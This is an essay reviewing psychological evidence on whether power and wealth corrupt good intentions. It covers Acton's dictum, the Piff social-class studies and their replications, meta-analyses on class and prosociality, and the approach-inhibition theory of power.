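# Does Power Corrupt Good Intentions? Psychological Evidence, Evolutionary Explanations and Control of Powerful AI

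## What does it mean to say that power corrupts?

The claim that power corrupts is usually causal, meaning that a person who gains power comes to behave worse than they would have without it. The idea is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* recounts how Plato, Aristotle, Machiavelli, Hobbes and Montesquieu all wrote about rulers who govern for themselves or their faction. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have since tested parts of the claim with laboratory games, surveys and the records of people in office. Corruption is most puzzling in people who began with good intentions, since someone who always wanted to be a tyrant needs no special explanation.

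The famous wording comes from Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, in a letter of 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican priest and historian. Acton had reviewed two volumes of Creighton's history of the papacy for the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton edited. In his covering note, Acton called the review "the work of an enemy", according to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*. The letters that followed, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), are about how historians should judge the dead. Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. Acton replied that the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws, and that this alone settled their reputation. He objected just as strongly to what he took to be Creighton's rule that historians should presume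 popes and kings innocent.

Acton wrote that if there is any presumption, it should be against holders of power and should increase with their power, because historians have to judge those whom the courts could not. He continued, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The next sentence, which is quoted less often, begins "Great men are almost always bad men", and he thought this true even of those who had influence without authority. His examples were Elizabeth I, who had reportedly asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III, who had reportedly ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan. The dictum therefore began as a rule that historians should suspect the powerful, and Acton supported it with a list of crimes. He did not compare these rulers with their younger selves or ask what other people would have done in their place.

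In his reply, Creighton agreed that the morality of men in power is "almost always lower than the morality of the mass of men", and admitted he had been too easy on Sixtus IV, the pope who sanctioned the Spanish Inquisition. But he wrote that rulers were men like himself, tempted by power and "trammeled" by the institutions they represented, and that wrongdoing for an institution is still wrong but not quite the same as wrongdoing for oneself. He also thought that a clear ideal of society was dangerous to the people who held it, and that the medieval Church's ideal had led to the Inquisition.

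### Power, status and wealth

Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define power as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". The less powerful side depends on the other for rewards, or to escape punishments, more than the other depends on it. A manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want one, and less power if they can find similar work elsewhere. Status is the respect or admiration that other people give, and they can take it back. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) adds voluntary deference to the definition and distinguishes status from both power and financial success. Wealth is what a person owns. It brings power when others need what the owner can give or withhold, so a rich recluse may have very little power. Social class is broader, covering income, education and occupation,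 or a person's own sense of where they stand.

Power and status often go together. *Examining the Connection Between Position-Based Power and Social Status across Seventy Cultures* (Wasiel, Górski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 18,096 people about how much control various powerholders had and how much respect they received. Control and respect rose together in most regions, but not in Western and post-Soviet countries.

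The distinction matters because power and status can push behaviour in opposite directions. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined the results of 132 samples in a meta-analysis and found that unethical behaviour went up with power and down with status. Similarly, in experiments described in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, participants who felt powerful treated others less fairly, while those who felt high in status treated them more fairly. However, in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help when doing so could damage their own reputation. A plausible explanation for these results is that people with status have respect to lose, so they behave well when others can see it but hold back when doing right would make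 them unpopular.

Findings about wealth are also weak evidence about how power affects people such as ministers or prison guards. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports a small association between higher class and greater generosity. *The Interrelations Between Social Class, Personal Relative Deprivation, and Prosociality* found no significant link between generosity and objective class. In that study, people who resented having less than others like them tended to help less, even if they were well-off.

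### Corrupt acts and altruistic motives

The most common definition of corruption is the abuse of power by a public official for private gain. This covers more than bribery, including, for example, a tax commissioner who moves public money into his own account. But the definition still misses some cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on corruption points out. A gambler who pays a boxer to lose holds no public office, and police officers who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice gain nothing for themselves.

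Police officers who abuse their power may still care about justice as much as they did on their first day, which makes Acton's dictum hard to test. Acton was writing about character, while most studies count acts such as taking bribes, keeping money or breaking rules. These acts are evidence about character, but people can behave worse while their motives stay the same.

An altruistic motive is a desire for another person's welfare for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains this by distinguishing ultimate desires from instrumental ones. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street has an instrumental desire to go there, because going is only a means of getting the espresso. Similarly, a candidate may want poor voters to be better off because she cares about them, or because she wants their votes. The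 help looks the same in both cases, and researchers call it prosocial behaviour whatever the motive. Helping because it brings a return or avoids a penalty is called strategic cooperation.

Some ultimate desires, such as the desire to do one's duty or to obey God, are neither selfish nor altruistic. This complicates the idea of good intentions. A reformer can be unselfishly devoted to a cause and never have cared much about the people it was supposed to help.

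### Four explanations

Suppose that powerful people do behave worse on average. At least four different things could be going on.

1. Power changes motives. Someone who cared about others comes to care less.
2. Power lets existing motives show. The person wanted the same things all along, and power removes the fear or dependence that kept them in check.
3. Worse people seek or win power. The difference was there before anyone took office.
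4. Keeping power forces bad acts on anyone. A decent person in the same position would do much the same or lose the position.

Acton's letter mixes two of these views. His phrase "corruption by authority" describes a change in the person. His remark that great men are mostly bad even without authority suggests that bad men are the ones who become great, though he does not say so. Creighton's description of the popes as constrained and Machiavelli's advice that rulers may need to cultivate ruthlessness both fit the view that a position of power forces its holder to behave badly. Competitive bribery is a modern example. When every rival bribes the officials who award a contract, a firm that refuses is not seriously considered, so even firms that dislike bribery end up paying.

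Some experimental evidence supports the view that power brings out what is already in a person. Lamprinakos and colleagues reported in 2024 that power could increase or decrease cheating, depending on the thoughts people already had in mind. If that holds outside the laboratory, power corrupts only some people.

The explanations imply different outcomes when circumstances change. If power only removed a restraint, good behaviour should return when the restraint does, but if power changed the ruler's motives, the change might last after the ruler leaves office. If rivals force a ruler to behave badly, the ruler should be able to behave better once those rivals are gone. Choosing more honest candidates would help a great deal if the problem is who gains power, but very little if the job makes the same demands on everyone.

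Selection, meaning a difference that comes from who gains power, is easy to underestimate. If 100 of 1,000 people would abuse power, 10% of the other 900 seek office, and would-be abusers seek it at three times that rate, then the office-seekers include 90 people who would not abuse power and 30 who would. Would-be abusers therefore make up 25% of office-seekers but 10% of the population, without power having changed anyone. In general, if a share *p* of people would abuse power and they seek it at *k* times the rate of others, their share among the seekers is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

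The contest for office can add to this or undo it. If the would-be abusers are also three times as likely to win as other candidates, perhaps because they lie more readily, they take half the posts. If voters or appointment boards spot some of them and halve their chances, their share falls to one in seven.

Selection is hard to spot because most of these people had no chance to abuse power before they held any. An observer who followed the 30 into office would see clean records before and abuses after, just as if power had corrupted them. Data on office-holders therefore need a comparison group, ideally people who narrowly failed to win the same office. Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning power at random. Even then, a difference between the groups does not show whether power changed what people wanted or only what they dared to do.

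### Mechanisms and evolutionary reasons

Any of these patterns raises the question of why humans are like that. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, uses fever to show that biologists answer such questions in two ways. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that detects the relevant cues and raises body temperature, and how that mechanism develops in an individual. The other kind of explanation describes the advantage that fever gives and how the capacity for it evolved.

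A proximate mechanism for power's corrupting effect might be that people who feel secure pay less attention to what others need. An evolutionary reason might be that ancestors who exploited high rank left more children. The first could be true and the second false if the inattention is a side effect that gave no reproductive advantage, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The evolutionary reason for a behavior need not be anyone's motive, even a hidden one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on altruism, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson point out that natural selection could well have made parents care about their children's welfare for its own sake, because children who survive pass on their parents' genes. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* criticizes some theorists of cooperation for assuming that help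 which evolved because it was repaid must come from a selfish motive, even though these theorists accept that evolutionary explanations don't identify motives. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky relies on the distinction between motives and evolutionary reasons when he argues that evolution made reformers who are sincere and abuse power anyway.

### Effect sizes, priming and replication

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so an *r* of 0.1 between power and cheating would account for 1% of the variation in cheating. The measure *d* gives the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. For bell-shaped data, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the other about 56% of the time, and a *d* of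 0.8 raises that to about 71%. A small average effect can still matter when one person's decisions affect millions of people. It could also reflect a large change in a few people, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that power transforms nearly everyone.

Power priming means making people feel powerful briefly, often by having them write about a time when they had power over somebody. It is inexpensive, and researchers can assign it at random, but participants gain no control over anyone. *Interpersonal Power* (2015) notes that scholars have treated power as a state, a trait and a psychological experience, and have measured it differently as a result. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 245 samples and found that feeling powerful predicted behaviour better than holding power did. Holding power made people less inhibited by making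 them feel powerful, but it also had a direct effect that made them more inhibited.

A preregistered replication repeats an earlier study with the method and analysis fixed in advance. This stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked, which can make a chance result look like a real effect. When a preregistered replication with a large sample finds no effect, it usually deserves more weight than the original study.

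### What a collapse of altruism would look like

The studies collected in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* show that people give more when somebody is watching. A generous record before taking office is therefore poor evidence of altruism, and a drop in generosity afterwards is poor evidence that the person lost their altruism, because they may never have had any.

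The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades on ways to tell the difference. In one experiment, students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student, and then had a chance to offer her some of their time. Batson and his colleagues asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read objectively. Some believed that a refusal would stay secret, and others that Janet and the experimenter would know. Students who had imagined her feelings offered more help whether or not anyone would find out. In another experiment, students watched "Elaine", an actress, appear to receive electric shocks, and then had a chance to take her place. Those who felt for her tended to agree even when they could leave at once.

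The results fit altruism better than fear of blame or a wish to escape an unpleasant sight. They do not fully settle the question, because students who felt strongly for Elaine may have helped because they expected the memory to trouble them after they left. When Batson's team described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even sympathetic students tended to look after themselves, so a person can have an altruistic desire and still act on a stronger one.

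Evidence of a collapse would therefore have to show that people who once helped in secret, at some sacrifice to themselves and when they could easily have avoided it, stopped doing so after gaining power, while a comparable group without power continued. The powerful would have to know about the need, since people who have only stopped noticing it may help again when someone points it out. Helping would also have to require no greater sacrifice than before, or else a busier and more dangerous life could explain the change. If they withdrew only the help that others could see or repay, they had more likely been cooperating strategically from the start.

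No study described so far meets all of these conditions. An experiment by Hadar and colleagues comes close to meeting the secrecy condition. In it, 150 people anonymously played a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Players who felt more powerful gave more, and players who felt higher in status gave less. Nobody in the game gained or lost real power, so the result cannot show that power made anyone kinder. But if power caused a general collapse, we would expect players who felt more powerful to give less.

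## Are rich people less generous or less honest?

Wealth, like power, frees people from depending on others, and this independence might be one way that power corrupts. Rich people are also much easier to find and test than ministers or kings. For a few years after 2012, psychologists seemed to have shown that rich people behave worse than everyone else.

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reports seven studies, and in all seven, people of higher social class behaved less ethically. In one of the two studies done on the road, observers watched a San Francisco Bay Area crossroads with stop signs on all sides. They rated the status of 274 cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance, and noted whether each driver cut in before their turn. Thirty-four drivers (12.4%) did. With each step up the scale, the odds of cutting in rose by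 about 43%, after the researchers adjusted for traffic, time of day and the driver's apparent age and sex. The Journalist's Resource gives a rate of nearly 30% for the highest-status cars, but the sample had only 27 of these, so the figure comes from about eight drivers.

In the other road study, an accomplice of the researchers stepped up to a pedestrian crossing when a car was about 15 metres away with nothing in front of it. Of 152 drivers, 53 (34.9%) drove on without giving way, which is illegal in California. The odds of driving on rose by about 48% with each step up in the car's status. Only 5 cars were in the lowest status category and 13 in the highest.

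The other studies used questionnaires and games. Among 105 Berkeley students, those who placed themselves higher on a ten-rung ladder of money, education and jobs were more likely to say they would do something dishonest. *On Wealth and Wrongdoing* (Piff, 2012) describes one scenario, in which a Starbucks clerk hands over too much change and the customer keeps it. Another 108 adults imagined hiring someone for a job they knew would disappear in six months, and those of higher class were less willing to admit this if the candidate asked. An online dice game was rigged to give all 195 players a total of 12. The players reported their own totals for a prize draw, and those of higher class overstated theirs more, though only 31 people overstated at all.

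To change how high in rank people felt, researchers randomly assigned 129 students to compare themselves with people at either the very top or the very bottom of the social ladder. They then left each student alone with a jar of sweets meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Students who had compared themselves with the poorest, and so felt higher in rank, took 1.17 sweets on average, while the others took 0.60. Of the seven studies, only this one could show that rank caused bad behaviour, but like power priming, it altered a feeling that probably lasted a few minutes.

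### Is greed the reason?

Piff and colleagues thought that people with plenty of money and little need of others come to put themselves first and see greed as good. In the hiring and dice studies, higher-class people approved more of greed, and class no longer significantly predicted lying or cheating once the researchers accounted for this attitude. In the last study, 90 adults listed either three benefits of greed or three things about their day, then rated how likely they were to steal cash, take bribes or overcharge customers at work. Higher-class people gave higher ratings than lower-class people after writing about their day, but lower-class people's ratings were about as high as those of higher-class people after listing the benefits of greed. Piff and colleagues concluded that the classes may not differ in their capacity for wrongdoing, only in how they behave by default.

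If this is right, a comfortable position changes what people value. But the same paper also suggests that rich people have more privacy at work and can deal more easily with the consequences of misconduct. Those advantages would weaken the restraints on them without changing their values.

### Seven successes out of seven

The psychologist Gregory Francis soon objected that the results were too consistently positive, an argument Neuroskeptic (2012) explains in *Rich People May Not Be So Unethical*. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Because the samples were small and the effects modest, each of the seven studies had a power of only about 50% to 88%. Francis calculated that all seven would succeed about 2% of the time even if the effect was real. He suspected that the researchers had left out failed experiments, or had run the studies in a way that made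 positive results too likely, perhaps without realising it.

Piff and colleagues denied having any unpublished experiments and disputed the assumptions behind the 2% figure. The objection to their work is also compatible with a real effect that is smaller than the published one, and only new data could settle the matter.

Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, repeated the greed experiment in four samples of 114 to 306 people. Writing in praise of greed generally made people more willing to misbehave, as in the original. Higher-class people reported less misconduct in one sample, and class made no significant difference in the other three, so the study did not reproduce the class effect that Piff and colleagues had found. When they pooled these results with the original, Balakrishnan and colleagues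 found no sign that praising greed affected the classes differently.

The road studies have not replicated reliably either. Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, ran preregistered replications of both, with samples large enough to detect the original effects, and found no link between status and bad driving. *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) describes a separate attempt in a small Austrian city, using a car-rating scheme supplied by Piff. Of 374 drivers, 72 (19.3%) failed to stop at the crossing, and car status did not predict which ones. In Innsbruck, where a woman waited at an unmarked spot and drivers had no legal duty to stop, 176 of 365 let her cross, and car status again did not predict which ones. The same article lists three other research teams whose results agreed with Piff's, so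 the record is mixed. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, records another failed replication, from a student project.

Cars are a poor measure of wealth because some people spend most of their money on a car. A traffic fine is also less of a penalty for rich drivers because they can pay it more easily.

The largest test of the hiring study came from Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025). In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, they preregistered repeats of 35 findings about class and recruited 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India, each of whom answered part of the material. In the United States, France and India, higher-class people were slightly more willing to tell the candidate the truth, the opposite of the original result. In Switzerland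 there was no clear difference. However, higher-class people scored higher on narcissism and entitlement in every country but Switzerland. These results are broadly consistent with the idea that privilege makes people think more of themselves, but not with the idea that it makes them lie more.

### Surveys and misdelivered letters

Researchers outside psychology had long found that better-off people give and volunteer more. In *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) tested Piff's findings in eight studies, most of them using large German, American and international surveys. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger share of their income. They also volunteered more and helped more in everyday situations. In an economic game with 1,421 players, they trusted strangers more and were more trustworthy. Korndörfer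 and colleagues did not find the opposite pattern for any country, type of help or measure of class.

This seems to conflict with the familiar claim that the poor give away a bigger share of what they have. In one American survey, donor households with an average income of $10,531 gave 4.3% of it, while those averaging $158,388 gave 2.1%. But these figures leave out households that gave nothing, which are more common among the poor. If one in ten poor households gave 4% and eight in ten rich households gave 2%, then across all households the poor would give an average of 0.4% of their income and the rich 1.6%.

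In surveys, people may exaggerate their good deeds, and rich people may give more only because they miss the money less. *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) describes a field experiment designed to avoid both problems. Experimenters dressed as postal workers put envelopes into the wrong letterboxes at 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The envelopes were semi-transparent, so anyone could read the card inside from a grandfather to his grandson Joost and see that he had enclosed €5 or €20. Half of the envelopes held cash, and the other half held a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use, so nobody would gain anything by keeping it.

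Rich households returned 81% of the envelopes and poor households 38%. The rates were 77% and 28% for envelopes containing cash, and 86% and 48% for those containing the transfer card, so temptation explains only part of the gap. Poor households also returned fewer envelopes the longer it had been since payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After adjusting for this and for the distance to a postbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found a gap of 31 percentage points for the transfer cards.

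The experimenters looked for less flattering explanations of why rich households returned more letters. Postal workers were not keeping the letters, and most tenants in similar housing checked their mailbox daily and knew how to return post. When the card told poor households that Joost was struggling to pay his bills, 53% returned the letter, hardly more than before. The experimenters also offered households €20 to post an envelope, and 60% of poor households and 69% of rich ones did. Rich households were therefore more likely to post an envelope for a stranger than for their own profit.

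That is good evidence against the selfish-rich hypothesis, since the participants didn't know they were being watched. But it concerns a three-minute favour in one city and does not show that money was the cause. Holland, Silva and Mace (2012) found a similar pattern with letters dropped in the street. In *Lost Letter Measure of Variation in Altruistic Behaviour in 20 Neighbourhoods*, they report that the odds of return were 91% lower in London's poorest study areas than in the wealthiest, although nobody can tell who picks up a dropped letter. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a similar experiment across city suburbs, found that helping was associated with residents' education and occupation, but not consistently with their economic resources.

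### How big is the difference?

The small association between class and generosity that Kara-Yakoubian reported comes from the largest meta-analysis on the subject. *Social class and prosociality* (Wu et al., 2025) combined 1,106 effects from 471 studies of 2,340,806 people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial (*r* = .065, 95% confidence interval .055 to .075). The correlation was almost the same for objective measures of class, such as income and education (.066), as for people's own sense of their rank (.063).

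An *r* of .065 means that class and prosocial behaviour share about 0.4% of their variation. If both follow bell curves and we pick two people at random, the one of higher class will be the more prosocial about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The table gives the same conversion for the main subdivisions of the data, including some from the *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*.

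| Measure | *r* | Pairs in which the higher-class person is more prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | .065 | 52.1% |
| Acts that use up money, time or other resources | .079 | 52.5% |
| Intentions only | .039 | 51.2% |
| Public behaviour | .065 | 52.1% |
| Private behaviour | .016 | 50.5% |
| Acts that people report | .104 | 53.3% |
| Acts that researchers observe | .016 | 50.5% |

The difference between costly acts and intentions fits the authors' view that better-off people are more able to help, not more willing. The gap between public and private behaviour is more direct evidence about motives. If rich people are more generous only when others can see, their extra generosity may be strategic, and might disappear in someone secure enough not to need anyone's approval. *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) mentions reputation and the wider social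 networks that higher-class people tend to have as possible reasons, but notes that only a few studies addressed the question.

There are reasons to be cautious about this gap. Batruch and colleagues tested whether higher-class people hold back more when they give in private, and found no evidence of it in any of their four countries. The Dutch households that returned Joost's letters had no audience either. The private correlation is also close to zero, so rich people seem to be about as generous as others when nobody is looking. We would not expect that if comfort had reduced their concern for other people.

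The gap between reported and observed acts suggests that even the correlation of .065 may overstate the generosity of the rich. Boasting is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because parents, teachers and colleagues gave much the same picture as the participants did. Part of the gap may come from who receives the help. In the supplement, the correlation is .082 for help that goes to or through organisations, such as charities, and only .015 for help to strangers. Surveys tend to cover donating and volunteering, whereas laboratory games mostly involve strangers.

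*Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, 2026) reanalysed the part of Wu's data that covered real behaviour and objective class, a total of 513 effects from 679,721 people. It separated help that involves meeting the person in need from help that does not, and help that costs money from help that takes only time or effort. The correlation between class and helping was .03 when people met face to face and .10 when they did not, rising to .12 when the help also cost money, as in donating to a charity.

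Stark and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. Working-class people feel more connected to others, so they respond to someone in front of them, but they have less money to give. The point about money is convincing, but the evidence on connection is weaker. Stark and colleagues measured connection in a German survey with a single question about how far people's lives depend on themselves, and the effect they found on time spent caring for others was very small. Batruch and colleagues found that lower-class people saw themselves as more connected to others only in India. Meeting someone in need removed most of rich people's apparent advantage but didn't reverse it, since none of the correlations in the reanalysis was negative.

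### What does becoming rich do?

These studies compare rich people with everyone else. The rich also tend to have had more schooling and steadier jobs, and some may have got rich because they were ruthless, or because other people found them trustworthy. To isolate the effect of money, researchers need to study people who received it by luck.

In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Dwyer, Brady and colleagues (2023) studied 200 people who had each received US$10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. They lived in three lower-income countries (Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya) and four high-income ones (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States). On average, they spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in gifts to charity. The researchers had asked half of them to share their spending on Twitter and the other half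 to keep it private, expecting publicity to make people more generous, but it made little difference.

So these people did not hoard their sudden gain, even without a public audience. But they still had to tell the researchers how they spent the money, and people who have just received a stranger's gift may feel they ought to pass some of it on. Spending that benefits others can also mean a family meal or a relative's school fees. More importantly, $10,000 does not move anyone into a higher class or free them from needing an employer, a landlord or friends.

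Evidence from lottery prizes, which can be much larger, is less reassuring, though it concerns political opinions more than conduct. Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, compared British winners before and after their win and found that they moved to the right politically and became less egalitarian, more so after bigger wins. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006), in *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution*, found that winning made Americans more hostile to estate taxes but had little effect on their broader views about inequality. Winners may simply have noticed that they now had more to lose from taxation. This change still matters because people who come to believe that their own interests are fair could do harm without feeling greedy, but opposing a tax is very different from cheating or refusing to help someone.

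In the envelope experiment, return rates in poor households fell by about eight percentage points with each week after payday. These households behaved better when they had money in hand, so relief from hardship may make people more considerate, whatever the effect of great wealth. If the effect of money changes direction between poverty and vast wealth, a single correlation across the whole population would not show the change.

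### How far does this reach billionaires?

We can infer little about billionaires from these studies. The rich households in the envelope experiment had an average wealth of about €2.5 million, roughly 90 times that of the poor ones. Someone with €1 billion has 400 times as much as those rich households, which is a larger proportional gap. Wu's meta-analysis covers 2.3 million people, but with roughly 3,000 billionaires among 8 billion people, a random sample of that size would include only about one.

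*Giving behavior of millionaires* (Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy, 2015) reports an experiment with people who had at least €1 million in the bank. The millionaires were more generous than any other group in earlier research of this kind, and they gave more to poor recipients who had no power than to those who could punish a selfish offer. This counts against the idea that rich people are generous only when they have to be. But the sums were trivial to them, and they knew they were in a study.

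Famous philanthropists do not settle whether rich people are less generous, either. Piff and colleagues named Bill Gates and Warren Buffett as exceptions to their findings. But someone who gives away 90% of a $1 billion fortune still has $100 million, and usually gains admirers and influence over how others live. The gift may do enormous good, but it is little evidence of what the giver would do if giving required real personal sacrifice.

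The most serious gap is that the studies measured small acts toward strangers, such as returning a letter or stopping at a crossing. A billionaire may decide whether a town keeps its main employer or which candidate can afford to run. A correlation of .065 among ordinary earners is a poor guide to how anyone would use that much control over things other people depend on.

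## How does feeling powerful change behaviour?

A rich person may not have power over anyone, so psychologists also study power directly. They compare managers with subordinates, ask people how powerful they feel, or use power priming to create the feeling for a few minutes. Most of this research builds on the approach-inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. It describes how power could quickly change what people do, even if their goals stay the same.

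### From rewards to action

The theory starts from the premise that powerful people have more money, praise and comfort within reach than people with little power, and less reason to fear that others will punish or obstruct them. Keltner and colleagues connected these differences to two systems that many psychologists believe regulate action. The approach system responds to possible rewards and prompts people to pursue them, while the inhibition system responds to threats and makes people stop and check.

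Suppose that the head of a department and a junior employee both think of a way to reorganise the office. The head focuses on what the department could gain, judges the idea quickly, perhaps relying on stereotypes about the staff, and feels enthusiastic, so the head announces the plan that afternoon. The junior employee focuses on who might object, thinks the idea through and feels nervous, so they say nothing.

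Keltner and colleagues also predicted that powerful people would be more likely to treat others as a means to their own ends and to behave inappropriately. They expected these tendencies to depend on how secure the power was and whether its holder had to answer to anyone. An official who faces an audit should therefore be more cautious than a ruler who answers to no one.

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) tested the theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, a meta-analysis of 1,712 effect sizes from 432 manuscripts, covering 813 separate samples and 269,534 people. As the theory predicts, people with more power paid more attention to rewards, thought more automatically, felt more positive emotion and acted with less restraint. They also paid less attention to threats, deliberated less, felt less negative emotion and held back less, but these four associations were smaller.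 Attention, thought and emotion all helped explain the link between power and behaviour, but emotion explained most of it.

If that is right, people who feel powerful act boldly mainly because they feel good, and much less because they have changed their minds about what they are entitled to do. But a meta-analysis of associations cannot show which of these comes first. Cheerful people may already feel more powerful, and acting boldly may make people feel powerful. A stricter test would change people's emotions without changing their power, and measure whether their behaviour changed.

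Researchers also disagree about whether power adds drive or removes restraint. *Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, a review of two decades of research, argues that it removes restraint. It says power makes failure seem less likely and less painful, makes other people's thoughts and feelings harder to notice, and shuts out distractions from the goal. Sabey and colleagues' finding that power is more closely tied to reward than to threat fits better with the view that power adds drive. The two are hard to separate in practice, because someone who stops expecting to fail will probably feel both less afraid and more enthusiastic.

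### Boldness and selfishness

Disinhibited behaviour is anything a person would otherwise have held back from doing, whether good, bad or neither. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known experiment in which a fan blew cold air in people's faces. Those who had just recalled having power were more likely than the others to move the fan, which was bolder but harmed nobody.

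Worry about making a scene can stop someone from insulting a colleague, but it can also stop them from helping a stranger who has collapsed in the street. Without that worry, both acts become more likely. Sabey found roughly this pattern in people with power, as he explains in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*. They were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, take risky decisions and commit sexual harassment. The meta-analysis by Wei and Jiao found a similar pattern. Power correlated at .21 with constructive bold behaviour, such as voicing suggestions or sharing knowledge, and at .19 with harmful bold behaviour, including cheating, aggression and corruption.

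Sabey goes further than this. "Power is like caffeine," he says, meaning that it strengthens whatever was already there, and he advises companies to choose carefully whom they promote. This would fit the view that power reveals motives and does not change them. But a rise in both helping and aggression does not show that kind people become kinder and cruel people crueller, because the same manager might do more of both. To test the idea, researchers would need to first measure how people behave, then give some of them power and see whether the existing differences grow.

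Boldness could also explain some abuses by people who mean well. A reformer who is sure that her plan will help may go ahead despite warnings of harm, because the warnings no longer worry her. She could still care about the people she is harming as much as she did before she took office.

### Does feeling powerful make people less helpful?

Sabey's statement that the powerful help more needs some qualification. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) pooled 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, using only experiments that made people feel powerful temporarily. They found no significant effect on prosocial behaviour overall. Results did not clearly differ by whether the experimenters gave people a role with power, asked them to remember having it, or exposed them to ideas related to it. Results were also similar in Eastern and Western samples,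 and in published and unpublished work.

Wei and Jiao's figures are closer to this result than to Sabey's. They found a correlation of −.07 between power and helping, giving or trusting, with a confidence interval from −.15 to just above zero. The results may differ partly because many of the people in studies of those who generally feel powerful, or who hold senior jobs, have more means and more opportunities to help. Differences in how researchers classify behaviour may also contribute. Wei and Jiao counted altruism as restrained but conspicuous generosity as bold, so two researchers could classify the same act differently and reach different conclusions about the theory.

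The average effect on helping was about zero, but results varied widely between experiments. Zhu and colleagues found that some of this variation depended on whether other people could see the help. When others could see it, people who felt powerful gave considerably more help (*g* = 0.75, where *g* is interpreted like *d*). When nobody could see it, they gave less (*g* = −0.37), though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Feeling powerful also increased helping when the appeal stressed benefits to the helper (*g* = 0.72), but not when it stressed benefits to others (*g* = −0.07). These results are what we would expect if power made people keener on rewards, including a good reputation.

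However, the evidence on visibility is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Only 10 of the 106 effects involved clearly visible help. Four of those, including the three largest, come from a thesis and an article whose experiments have the same group sizes and the same proportions of women, so some participants may have been counted twice. The other six still average about 0.6, which is sizeable. But five of the ten effects for visible help also involved appeals to self-interest, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

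The result for unseen help is weaker still. More than a dozen entries in Zhu and colleagues' appendix give an effect outside its own confidence interval, typically a negative effect with an entirely positive interval. Five of the 13 effects for unseen help have this problem. If the intervals are right and the signs are wrong, feeling powerful may not reduce unseen help at all. In Hadar and colleagues' anonymous dictator game, players who felt more powerful gave more.

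### Holding power without feeling it

A prime creates the feeling of power without the control, whereas some people with real control over others do not feel powerful. In Wei and Jiao's data, the correlation between holding power and feeling powerful was only about .42. The two also had different associations with behaviour:

| | Bold behaviour | Restrained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Holding power | .09 (39 samples) | .09 (5 samples) |
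| Feeling powerful | .23 (154 samples) | −.16 (63 samples) |

If we pick two people at random, the one who feels more powerful will be bolder about 57% of the time, and the one who holds more power about 53% of the time.

Wei and Jiao explain the gap by suggesting that power affects behaviour only once a person notices it. A new manager may control budgets and promotions but still feel like a junior, and so keep deferring to others. Someone with no formal authority may be confident of getting their way and act accordingly. On this account, any effect of holding power that is separate from feeling powerful comes from people who have power without realising it.

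That explanation seems incomplete. Most ministers know they hold power, and if they are careful it may be because journalists, courts and rivals are watching, or because they feel responsible for the outcome. The difference between the two rows could also come partly from measurement. People who describe themselves as influential may well describe themselves as outspoken too, while a job title doesn't depend on the person's opinion of themselves. As Wei and Jiao point out, only five papers looked at whether holding power makes people more restrained. That is far too few to conclude that it does, but it is a reason not to assume that holding a powerful position has the same effects as feeling powerful.

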